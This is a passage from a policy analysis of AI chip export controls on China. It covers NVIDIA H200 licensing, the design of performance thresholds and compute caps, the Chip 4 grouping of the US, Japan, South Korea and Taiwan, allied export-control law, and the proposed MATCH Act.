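American export licences led to few sales at first. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries despite a growing number of licensed buyers. Beijing then began to issue import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US was thought to allow each Chinese company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

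NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

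Those 600,000 chips, which Beijing was turning away during a shortage, have more computing power than all the Ascend 910C processors that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than depend on better ones from NVIDIA. This is a problem for any suppliers group that hopes to bargain with China, because an offer of chips has little value to a government that doesn't want its companies to buy them.

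Chinese companies have also found ways to use better chips than the H200. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on NVIDIA's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. Companies that rent chips there don't need a specially designed version. A company that commented on the 2022 rule warned about renting, and the Bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

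It acted three years later, announcing a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from restricted countries, including China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

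### Fixed lines and slow revisions

A chip just above a threshold may be impossible to sell to China, while one just below it needs no licence. That difference can be worth billions of dollars, so a chipmaker will spend a lot to get under the threshold and will give up whatever costs it least. It also has the advantage of designing its chip after the rule is public.

NVIDIA's first chip designed around each rule appeared within weeks. The United States could act alone, yet it took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and another 18 months to restrict the H20. A suppliers group would probably be slower because its members would have to agree.

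Groups can change a metric, though. In December 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new formula for computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American law the following April. Four months is quick, but that doesn't include the negotiations, and a public debate about a new threshold gives buyers time to stockpile. The Bureau made a similar point about its 2022 rule when it rejected calls for a long delay before such rules take effect.

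Tightening the control threshold would hurt most the member whose company sells the chip just below it. For AI chips, that member is usually the United States. Reuters reports that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, lobbied for months before the US government eased its policy on the H200. If every member had to consent to a change, the United States could therefore veto tighter rules on NVIDIA's products. But the group would also benefit from requiring consent to loosen a rule, because the United States could not have approved the H200 alone under that requirement.

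### More metrics and moving thresholds

The simplest remedy is to measure more properties, but its effect depends heavily on how the rule combines them. The 2022 control applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so NVIDIA needed to reduce only one property. If a rule covers any chip that exceeds even one limit, the designer has to stay below all of them. For example, a memory bandwidth limit of 3 terabytes a second would have covered the H20 regardless of its computing power.

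Every added limit also catches more harmless products and makes the rule harder to follow. One company told the Bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version, and that smaller firms might stop legitimate sales to be safe. The Bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculation.

Adding metrics doesn't remove the incentive to design chips that stay just below a threshold. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each would fall below every threshold in the 2023 rule and together have the computing power of an H100. They would be awkward to connect and would use more electricity than a single H100, but a buyer with no better option might accept those drawbacks.

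A group could instead agree on a threshold that changes automatically, so it would not have to renegotiate the number. American law already has a small-scale example. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't, such as a low transistor count. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit on that count rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

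It is less obvious which way a threshold for AI chips should move. If the aim is to keep a rival behind, the threshold could be a share of the best chip's performance. A 15 percent threshold would have been a TPP of about 2,370 when the H100 was the leading chip, which is almost exactly the H20's TPP. It would have risen to about 5,400 after NVIDIA introduced the B200. Buyers would get better chips every generation but stay equally far behind proportionally.

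Raising the threshold for controlled chips over time is a mistake if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out of careless hands. Matching a given level of capability takes less computing power every year, so the same chip becomes more useful and the threshold should arguably fall. But a falling threshold would soon cover ordinary computers. The European Union has a related problem with its AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU can update this number but has no formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise it tenfold.

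### Reviewing each sale

Case-by-case review makes designing around a rule much less useful, because officials can refuse a chip that complies with the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. They can also consider who is buying the chip, as a safety-conditioned regime must. The number of applications also seems manageable. The Bureau expected its January 2026 policy to add only about 100 a year, although a single application can cover a huge order.

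The weakness is that reviewers can be pressured. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. With a published threshold, outsiders can at least see when a government has departed from it. In a suppliers group, each government might also be lenient with its own companies, and buyers that met the safety conditions couldn't be sure of approval.

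Officials also know little about what happens after a sale. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who objects that the Bureau would struggle to verify how Chinese buyers used their H200s or where the chips went. Under the January rule, officials ask exporters for the buyer's security measures and a list of remote users from China and several other countries, but much of this information comes from the buyer.

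### Capping the total

The most direct remedy is to limit the total computing power a buyer can acquire. A limit of one billion TPP (total processing performance) would allow about 63,000 H100s or 422,000 H20s. NVIDIA would gain nothing by designing a chip just below a performance threshold, because every chip would count toward the limit in proportion to its computing power.

A cap on total TPP alone would still leave out memory bandwidth, the flaw the H20 exposed. The 422,000 H20s would have about eight times the total memory bandwidth of the 63,000 H100s, so a country that mainly wanted to run models would choose the H20s. Also capping total memory bandwidth would close most of that gap.

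Washington has twice tried to base chip controls on quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the volume of advanced chips for most countries, Export Compliance Daily reported. It made an exception for small amounts of computing power, which the law firm King & Spalding describes as an allowance per country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. In early 2026 the Bureau drafted another, which would have treated orders of fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips more lightly and required government approval for larger ones. For orders of more than 200,000, the host government would also have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft in March.

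Saif Khan, a former national security official quoted by Fudan University, agreed that the draft could help limit the spread of chips, but thought its worldwide scope suggested that Washington wanted leverage over allies. A cap agreed by several suppliers might meet less resistance, especially if it depended on safety rules instead of investment. The suppliers would then have to decide how to divide the permitted sales among their companies, which could be as contentious as the cap.

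The 2026 draft would also have set quantity thresholds that buyers could stay below. A company that wanted 5,000 chips could order 900 at a time through different subsidiaries, so officials would have to find out who owned each buyer. They would also need to count smuggled and rented chips. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At the power use that Sastry and colleagues give for a cluster of H100s, that is about 1.2 million uncounted chips.

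The January 2026 limit of half of American sales avoids some of this work, because NVIDIA knows how many chips it has sold in each country. But the limit applies separately to each model and rises with American demand, so it doesn't fix the total. If American customers had bought two million H200s, China could buy one million, plus AMD's chips under a separate limit. To cap the total, a suppliers group would have to set one number for all models and keep a registry like the one Belfield proposes. It could then use a TPP threshold only to decide which chips to count. A chip that fell just below the threshold would do less damage, because the group could add it to the count without having to ban it.

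## Chip 4 and the question of who belongs

The fourth premise of the argument for a suppliers group is that the supplier states can act together. Chip 4, sometimes called Fab 4, was an American attempt to organise four of them: the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their officials held a preliminary meeting in 2022 and a formal one in 2023, but they do not appear to have decided anything on export controls.

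### From proposal to video call

The Biden administration proposed Chip 4 in March 2022. Global Taiwan Institute's *The “Chip 4 Alliance” and Taiwan–South Korea Relations* (2023) lists its aims as spreading chip production across more countries, protecting companies' intellectual property, moving supply chains to friendly states and imposing uniform export controls on China. In July, officials said that Japan and Taiwan had agreed to join, according to The Korea Times (2022). South Korea hesitated, and Washington asked it for an answer by the end of August, according to Asia News Network (2022).

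Seoul agreed on 8 August to attend a preliminary meeting but rejected the last of those aims. It was willing to discuss a trusted-supplier pact, but not a denial regime. Lee Chang-yang, then industry minister, said South Korea had no plan to create a group that excluded a particular country, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea joining ‘Chip 4’ meeting despite Beijing’s opposition*. The government avoided the word "alliance" and spoke of a "consultative body". The next day, Foreign Minister Park Jin gave his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, the same assurance in person, according to The Korea Daily's *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao* (2022).

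The preliminary meeting took place online in September 2022, with directors or senior officials from each member, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Bangil' US Vice President Urges Japanese Semiconductor Industry*. Taiwan's economy minister said afterwards that the members had exchanged views and hoped to find ways to collaborate on supply problems. The following month, the United States issued sweeping chip controls on China without having secured its partners' cooperation.

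The first formal meeting, on 16 February 2023, was a one-hour video call. By then the group was officially named the U.S.-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group. A Taiwanese economic official told Taipei Times (2023) that the participants had focused on an early-warning system for chip shortages and had not discussed export controls or ties with China. No company took part, according to *US & Asian partners discuss supply chains* (2023), a Bloomberg report in Millennium Post. The trade article *Fab 4 hold video meeting* (2023) reports that Taiwan and South Korea were to handle manufacturing issues, Japan materials, and the United States the market.

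Washington was negotiating export controls at the time with a different set of countries. In January 2023 its ambassador to Japan named Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as the governments whose agreement it needed. South Korea's trade ministry denied being in any such talks, Taipei Times reported. Japan and the Netherlands reached their deal on chipmaking equipment at the end of that month. Two days before the Chip 4 call, a reporter asked Japan's industry minister what the deal would cost, since China had accounted for 33 percent of Japanese equipment makers' sales in fiscal 2021, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

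The United States, Japan and South Korea pursued even the early-warning system outside Chip 4, without Taiwan. In August 2023, they announced a pilot in which their diplomatic missions in selected countries would exchange information about supply chains, according to Mayer Brown's *US, Japan, South Korea Promise to Improve Supply Chain Monitoring* (2023).

Outsiders continued to credit Chip 4 with more than it had done. Lee (2024), in *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*, warned of an OPEC-style cartel, though Chip 4, unlike OPEC, had set no production targets. Tech Wire Asia's *Is there really a Chip 4 Alliance?* more accurately described it, more than a year on, as officially still a proposal. None of the four governments seems to have announced another formal meeting, and the United States has since shifted its diplomacy to Pax Silica, a later and wider grouping.

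### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea had the most to lose from Chip 4. In 2020 it sent 41.1 percent of its chip exports to China and 20.8 percent to Hong Kong, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. RSIS (2024), a think tank in Singapore, notes that South Korea's chip exports to China fell for 15 months in a row after Seoul said it would attend the preliminary meeting. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because memory prices were collapsing worldwide for much of that time.

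South Korean chipmakers can redirect their exports more easily than they can move their factories in China. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. In 2023, the Global Taiwan Institute estimated that the Chinese plants made about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND, 40 to 50 percent of SK hynix's DRAM and 20 percent of its NAND. Both companies make their high-bandwidth memory, the product that matters most for AI, mainly in South Korea, so China has little direct control over it. But China could retaliate against the plants if Seoul restricted that product.

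Washington has leverage over the same plants because they use American equipment. After imposing export controls in October 2022, it gave both companies a one-year exemption. In 2023 it widened their status as "validated end users", which let the approved plants receive equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. The Commerce Department revoked that status at the end of 2025. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix now depends on annual licences, which limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity.

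Both companies are nonetheless raising equipment spending to upgrade their NAND lines in China through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Samsung told Reuters that it was working closely with Washington on the modernisation, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). The licence requirement covers American-made tools, so some of the new equipment may come from other countries, or American officials may be interpreting "upgrade" narrowly.

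They have been less flexible about Dalian. SK hynix wants to fill an empty cleanroom there with American tools and use the revenue to help pay for two NAND plants in New York state, which would cost about $45 billion. Its flash memory subsidiary, Solidigm, has met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August, according to the Reuters report in 凤凰网's *美国对华限制反伤450亿美元本土投资，SK海力士纽约建厂计划遇阻* (2026). In late October, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department still insisted that the United States did not want more of its tools going to China to upgrade or expand plants. The department had not formally refused a licence for the cleanroom tools. The two sides were also negotiating a separate licence for the equipment that Dalian needs just to keep running in 2027.

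China's state-run *Global Times* used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) accepts that Beijing wants to divide the allies but thinks the complaint has some basis, because Washington is burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. A multi-year maintenance licence would probably be one of the smallest concessions the United States could offer Seoul in return for joining a suppliers group. It would spare the companies an annual negotiation over whether their plants can operate, without adding capacity in China.

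South Korea refused to discuss export controls in Chip 4, but it has a bilateral working group with the U.S. Department of Commerce on dual-use export controls. Seoul may prefer to make such commitments quietly, so that Beijing has less reason to treat them as joining a bloc.

### Taiwan's seat

Taiwan was keen to take part, partly because it has a seat in so few other international forums. Most governments recognise Beijing rather than Taipei, and China tries to keep Taiwan out of international bodies. South Korea broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1992.

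Chip 4 got round this through its choice of host and representatives. The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, hosted the 2023 meeting. South Korea's chief representative was an official from its mission in Taipei, while its foreign and industry ministries only observed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest*. A suppliers group could copy this arrangement because, like CoCom, it would not need a treaty. But a ministry that only observes cannot easily commit its government to anything, so members might have to settle the substance in bilateral talks and use the joint meetings to confirm it.

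Taiwan's aims also fit some kinds of group better than others. It uses chips to win friends, and at a trade show in September 2026 its president presented it as a reliable, democratic supplier. Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said there that Taiwan uses technology "to connect with the world, not to control it", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). That message would be awkward to maintain in a suppliers group, where Taiwan's main contribution would be its power to withhold chips.

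Many Taiwanese also believe in a "silicon shield," the idea that China is less likely to attack while it depends on chips from Taiwan. Hsu and Reynolds (2024), in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, argue that a complete ban on advanced chips would weaken the shield by pushing China to make its own. They propose a technology alliance that would sell China chips under monitoring but not the machines for making them, much like CSET's plan. If they are right about the shield, Taiwan has its own reason to prefer conditional sales to a ban. But nobody can safely test the theory, and American controls have already cut Chinese companies off from much of what TSMC makes.

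Taiwan's bargaining position may be weakening as well. Under American pressure to move production, TSMC is investing $265 billion in factories in Arizona. As TSMC makes more of its advanced chips there, the United States has less need of Taiwan's consent to block a sale.

### Japan and its rivals

Japan had fewer reservations about Chip 4, although American chip policy had once worked against it. It used to dominate memory chips and gave up that position partly because of a clash with the United States over industrial policy, according to Taipei Times (2023). When the two countries agreed on principles for chip cooperation in May 2022, Japan's industry minister said he felt "a strange fate" in joining hands with the Americans, according to Jeong's *"The Strange Fate" Japan's True Intentions in US-Semiconductor Cooperation*.

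Japan saw a chance to rebuild its chip industry. It backed Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2-nanometre chips by 2027, and attracted a TSMC factory to Kumamoto that was finished before the one in Arizona. Joining an American-led group helped with the technology and the investment. It still risked losing sales, as the question about its toolmakers showed, but its companies had no equivalent of the Korean memory plants in China.

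Relations among the Asian members were a separate problem. Many South Koreans distrust Japan because of its colonial rule, and Japan's 2019 export restrictions gave chipmakers a recent grievance. Lee Chang-yang hoped that Chip 4 would help resolve that dispute. TSMC and Samsung compete directly in the foundry business, and South Korean companies worried about sharing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners*. Even an early-warning system needs some of this information, because a government can't predict a shortage without knowing about stocks and production plans, and a registry of every AI chip sold would need much more.

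### What the four could have blocked

Even if the four had overcome all this and agreed on common controls, there would still be the question of whether they included every main supplier of each production step. The table shows this for Chip 4 and three other groups, using the blocking sets worked out earlier. The other groups are the countries covered by the 2023 equipment deal (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands); Belfield's minimum list for a Secure Chips Agreement, which adds the Netherlands to Chip 4; and Just Security's CoCom 2.0, which adds both the Netherlands and Germany.

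| Production step | Chip 4 | 2023 equipment deal | Belfield's five | CoCom 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design software | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Wafers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Photoresist for EUV | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EUV machines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Etching and deposition tools | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foundry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
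| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Chip 4 could have denied a buyer finished AI chips at several steps, but it had much less control over chipmaking machines. The United States could have stopped sales of EUV machines through Cymer, the American maker of ASML's light source, but the four members could not have directed ASML's other business without Dutch help. *Clash or Consensus?* (2022), an article in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, estimates that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold about 90 percent of the capacity to produce advanced chipmaking equipment.

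The membership made sense for a group worried about shortages, because three of the four members produce most of the world's advanced chips and memory. It was a poor choice for holding back China's own chip industry, which depends on foreign machines. It would have suited a regime that makes chip supply conditional on safety fairly well, since suppliers can quickly withhold or resume shipments of finished chips. Hsu and Reynolds repeat the omission in their alliance, which names only Asian partners for the United States, although their plan relies on keeping the machines out of China.

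Adding the Netherlands helps most because it fills two gaps in the table. Germany fills the gap in wafers, but the better reason to include it is that ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf. *Clash or Consensus?* recommends adding the whole European Union, which would bring in both countries and 25 others that hold none of the steps in the table.

Each new member is also another government to persuade. In 2023 Germany, like South Korea, had yet to impose chip controls, and the Dutch doubted that broader ones were justified, according to The Diplomat's *US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Can Shape the 21st Century Global Order*. Neither European state recognises Taiwan, so a group of six would have to meet unofficially, as Chip 4 does. Five members seem enough to start with, provided that Germany agrees separately not to undercut them.

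### A simulation of coalitions with China

All these lists leave China out. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026), which introduces a benchmark for simulating policy with language models, offers evidence on whether coalitions could include both the American and Chinese sides. In one case study, models played 13 actors responding to the American chip controls of October 2022. Each model worked from public records about its actor, such as past decisions, company filings and lobbying. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both sides. When the researchers told the models to seek partners on the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both.

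That jump reflects the instructions more than how governments behave, and Le and colleagues also attribute the contrast to the instruction. The models were probably also trained on years of writing about US–China rivalry, so they may have repeated a familiar story. The public record contains little of what governments say in private, where a surprising bargain would start. The benchmark checks predictions such as whether a measure passes and whom it harms, but not whether these coalitions would form. In another run, which covered 15 policies, other actors approached China more often than any other partner.

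In July 2022, while Seoul was deciding how to answer Washington, the Chinese ambassador visited Yang Hyang-ja, a South Korean lawmaker and former Samsung executive. She later revealed that he had lobbied her to get China into Chip 4, according to Pan in *Chinese ambassador in Seoul once asked South Korean lawmaker to include Beijing*. Beijing never officially proposed a "Chip 5", so it is hard to know whether the ambassador was exploring a deal or only trying to slow South Korea down.

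## Whose law reaches the suppliers

A state controls a chokepoint only if its law lets it block a sale. ASML is a Dutch company, but to keep its machines out of a particular factory, a Dutch minister needs a law that covers the machines, and perhaps also the factory's owner, spare parts and repair engineers. Allied countries' laws often don't cover all of these. The United States has filled some of the gaps with its own law, and Congress is considering a bill that would require the US government to fill most of the rest.

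### What the allies' laws allow

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) compares American law with the laws of five other suppliers. All five can require a licence for advanced chips or chipmaking tools by putting them on a list. The United States can also restrict named buyers, particular uses, work by its citizens and goods made abroad. The allies have weaker versions of these powers or none. The table shows the legal position in March 2025.

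| | Legal ground for controlling chip technology | Use so far | What the law lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Public security or human rights, under Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation | Licences for advanced chipmaking tools since 2023, with several extensions | A list of restricted buyers; control of services, except for weapons and military uses |
| Germany | Essential security interests, foreign relations, or public order and security | Licences for wafer inspection and dry etching tools since 2024 | The same as the Netherlands |
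| Japan | International peace and security | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool since 2023, with later additions | A buyer list that goes beyond weapons programmes; control of most services |
| South Korea | The multilateral regimes' lists and, since August 2024, "equivalent" cooperation among states | No controls on advanced chip technology beyond the regimes' lists | A buyer list that goes beyond UN sanctions; control of most services |
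| Taiwan | Its own list of strategic high-tech goods | Licences for 12 categories of chipmaking tool sold to China, and a list of restricted buyers | Control of services under export law |

The European Union can't act for its members here. It can require them to license exports of the goods on its common list, which follows the multilateral regimes, but a government could still approve every application. Article 9 lets each member control other goods on its own. In principle, those controls apply to all destinations. German officials told CSIS that singling out one country requires sanctions, which need the agreement of every EU government.

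Dutch officials can still refuse a Chinese order, because they assess the product, its use, the buyer and the destination for each order. This kind of law fits poorly with a denial regime, which names its targets in advance, and would fit better with one that judged buyers by their conduct.

South Korea could once list only goods that the multilateral regimes had listed. The 2024 amendment may let it adopt a list agreed by a few states. A chip suppliers group could therefore give Seoul a legal basis it lacks when acting alone.

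American and allied controls on staff and servicing differ partly because governments read similar rules differently. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, because the Commerce Department decided that such help could support weapons of mass destruction. Most of the allies can also control services connected with those weapons, but they don't think advanced chip production qualifies. Servicing a machine usually also takes spare parts, which are goods, so a government can restrict some of the work by requiring licences for them.

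South Korea and Taiwan have other laws that protect industrial secrets. A Korean company needs the industry ministry's approval to export any of 76 listed technologies, and Taiwanese staff who work on sensitive technology must pass a review before they travel to China. But travel rules don't prevent remote work. A research institute funded by Taiwan's government found that the Chinese company Bitmain had engineers in Taiwan design controlled AI chips remotely.

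None of the five has a real equivalent of the American rule on goods made abroad. This gap weakened Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea. When Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal but defeated much of the purpose of the control.

Weak laws are only part of the reason the allies have done less than Washington wanted. In March 2024, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CSIS, American officials asked Germany to stop Zeiss optical components from reaching China, and Berlin was reluctant. Four months later, Germany used its existing law to control other chipmaking tools, so it could probably have controlled the optics too.

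### From an American machine to a refused Korean sale

In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened the foreign direct product rule, its rule on goods made abroad with American technology, to cover foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip. A chip made on an American machine counts as American, so CSIS concludes that the rule covers effectively every chip in the world.

Here is how it could stop a Korean sale:

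1. An American company sells an etching machine to a foundry in Taiwan.
2. The foundry uses the machine to make a simple controller chip that costs a few dollars.
3. A South Korean toolmaker buys the chip and builds it into a machine for making memory.
4. A Chinese chipmaker under American restrictions orders the Korean machine.
5. The controller chip brings the whole machine under American law. The Korean company has to apply to Washington for a licence, and Washington refuses.

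The South Korean government has made no decision at any stage, and Korean law may well permit the sale. The toolmaker complies because it would otherwise risk American penalties and might lose its supply of American parts.

The United States applied the wider rule to South Korea because it judged that the country had no equivalent controls. CSIS notes that South Korea might get an exemption if it adopted them. American rules already exempt some equipment from other allied suppliers, so a Dutch machine with the same controller chip might not need a licence.

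The United States can also impose conditions on the export of an important component. For example, it could let Cymer ship light sources to ASML in the Netherlands only if ASML kept the finished machines out of China. Most governments would recognise that the United States may set terms for exporting an American light source. They have more reason to object when the United States claims authority over a Korean machine worth millions because it contains a Taiwanese-made chip worth a few dollars. But a toolmaker can't easily avoid this wider rule, because almost all the chips it could buy come from factories that use American equipment.

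### The understanding of January 2023

When the United States restricted chip technology in October 2022, it acted without its allies and hoped they would follow. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes the risk that Dutch and Japanese companies would help China replace the American tools. The American rules identified 11 types of advanced tool that China couldn't buy elsewhere. China would probably have needed decades to replace them by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The controls also gave those companies a reason to help, since they would no longer face American competitors in China.

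The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023. They published no text, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". CSIS's sources confirmed two parts of the deal: the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China, and they would stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the tools that American companies could no longer sell there.

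Both governments announced their plans in March. Japan's rules took effect in July. The Dutch rules followed in September, about seven months after the understanding and almost eleven after the American controls. Chinese companies used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. They imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures include machines that the new rules would have allowed anyway, so not all of the extra $2.1 billion was stockpiling of restricted tools.

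Both governments used laws they already had, and Japan's dates from 1949, so a lack of legal power can't have been the main cause of the delay. The long gap between announcement and enforcement made matters worse because Chinese buyers knew roughly how long they had left to buy. A suppliers group could shorten that gap if each member drafted its regulations before anyone announced a decision.

The new controls were also looser than the American ones. Kevin Wolf's objections about staff and restricted buyers applied from the start. He also pointed out that Dutch and Japanese companies could still supply Chinese toolmakers with items that American companies could not. Reuters reported that Japan would review licence applications without the presumption of denial that the United States usually applies.

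Even so, persuasion had done much to win Dutch support for export controls. American officials reportedly won Dutch limits on EUV exports in 2019 by showing the country's leaders classified intelligence. In a 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The government extended its controls in September 2024 and again in 2025, and its trade minister gave security as the reason. By then it had its own case for restricting exports, so the policy should last longer than one adopted only to please Washington.

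### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied suppliers a deadline to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment equivalent to America's. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their exports. The STRIDE Act would instead have officials recommend such steps.

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April with bipartisan support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the text offered when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up its own version of the bill, which the committee approved on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

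Under the Senate text, an ally would have to refuse licences to send the most important tools anywhere in China. These include every immersion DUV machine and the etching and deposition tools for the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. The bill exempts existing plants, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, that are owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern.

The ally would also have to refuse licences for almost any other item within reach of American law if the customer was an advanced Chinese chipmaker or a Chinese toolmaker. That would close the gap Wolf identified in the 2023 understanding. Servicing would also need a licence, which the ally would be expected to refuse. The bill defines servicing to include remote advice, software updates and training.

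These are largely the powers that CSIS found missing from allied law. Even a Dutch government that wanted to comply would need some way to refuse sales to named companies and to stop ASML's engineers from advising them. The bill accepts policies with "the same practical effect", so strict licensing of machines and parts might be enough, but American officials would decide whether it was.

If American officials decided against an ally, they could apply American controls directly to its machines or restrict the use of essential American components. The bill would let them claim jurisdiction over foreign products with any American content, however small. The House text also suggests removing existing exemptions for allied suppliers. Officials could then block a Dutch sale on the same reasoning that blocks the Korean one.

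Sources differ on the deadline because the two versions do:

| | Senate bill as introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

So 240 days is both the ordinary deadline in the House text and the longest wait that the Senate text allows.

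The 150-day deadline is the better guide to the current proposal. *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave that figure in late November, and *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) gave it again on 5 December. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a press report that the office posted in July, said that an amendment to the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would include the MATCH Act. The House passed its own defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was still stalled on its version, according to MeriTalk. The 5 December report said that Congress hoped to hold a final vote before its year-end break, so the MATCH Act was not yet law and negotiators could still change the deadline.

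With a 150-day deadline, American controls would probably take effect before even a cooperative government could finish its own. In 2023 the Netherlands took about seven months to put its side of the understanding into effect, so it would have met a 240-day deadline but missed a 150-day one. CEPA estimates that the EU needs about a year to update its common control list. The argument for a short deadline is that Chinese companies would use a longer one to stockpile, as they did in 2023. The Senate text would require officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they extend the deadline.

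### Sovereignty, lost sales and Chinese counter-rules

The Dutch government objects that the bill applies American law outside American territory. It believes each country should decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed it, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Some members also want European measures to protect companies such as ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, says allies should settle export controls through consultation rather than impose them on one another.

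ASML calls the bill a terrible idea that would speed up China's development of its own tools. It also has a lot of money at stake. 葉 reports that China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's net sales and that JPMorgan expects the restrictions to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. That would be about half of its Chinese business, if China's share would otherwise have stayed the same. The bill would put similar pressure on the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

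Ricketts replies that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from building its own chip industry. This at least partly answers ASML's prediction about Chinese toolmakers, but not the Dutch complaint about who should decide. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers have lost sales because of that gap.

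The Dutch have some reason to suspect a commercial motive, however. The House text would bar officials from using the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. The Netherlands may also find it hard to negotiate, because the White House has described the bill as Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official who spoke to reporters.

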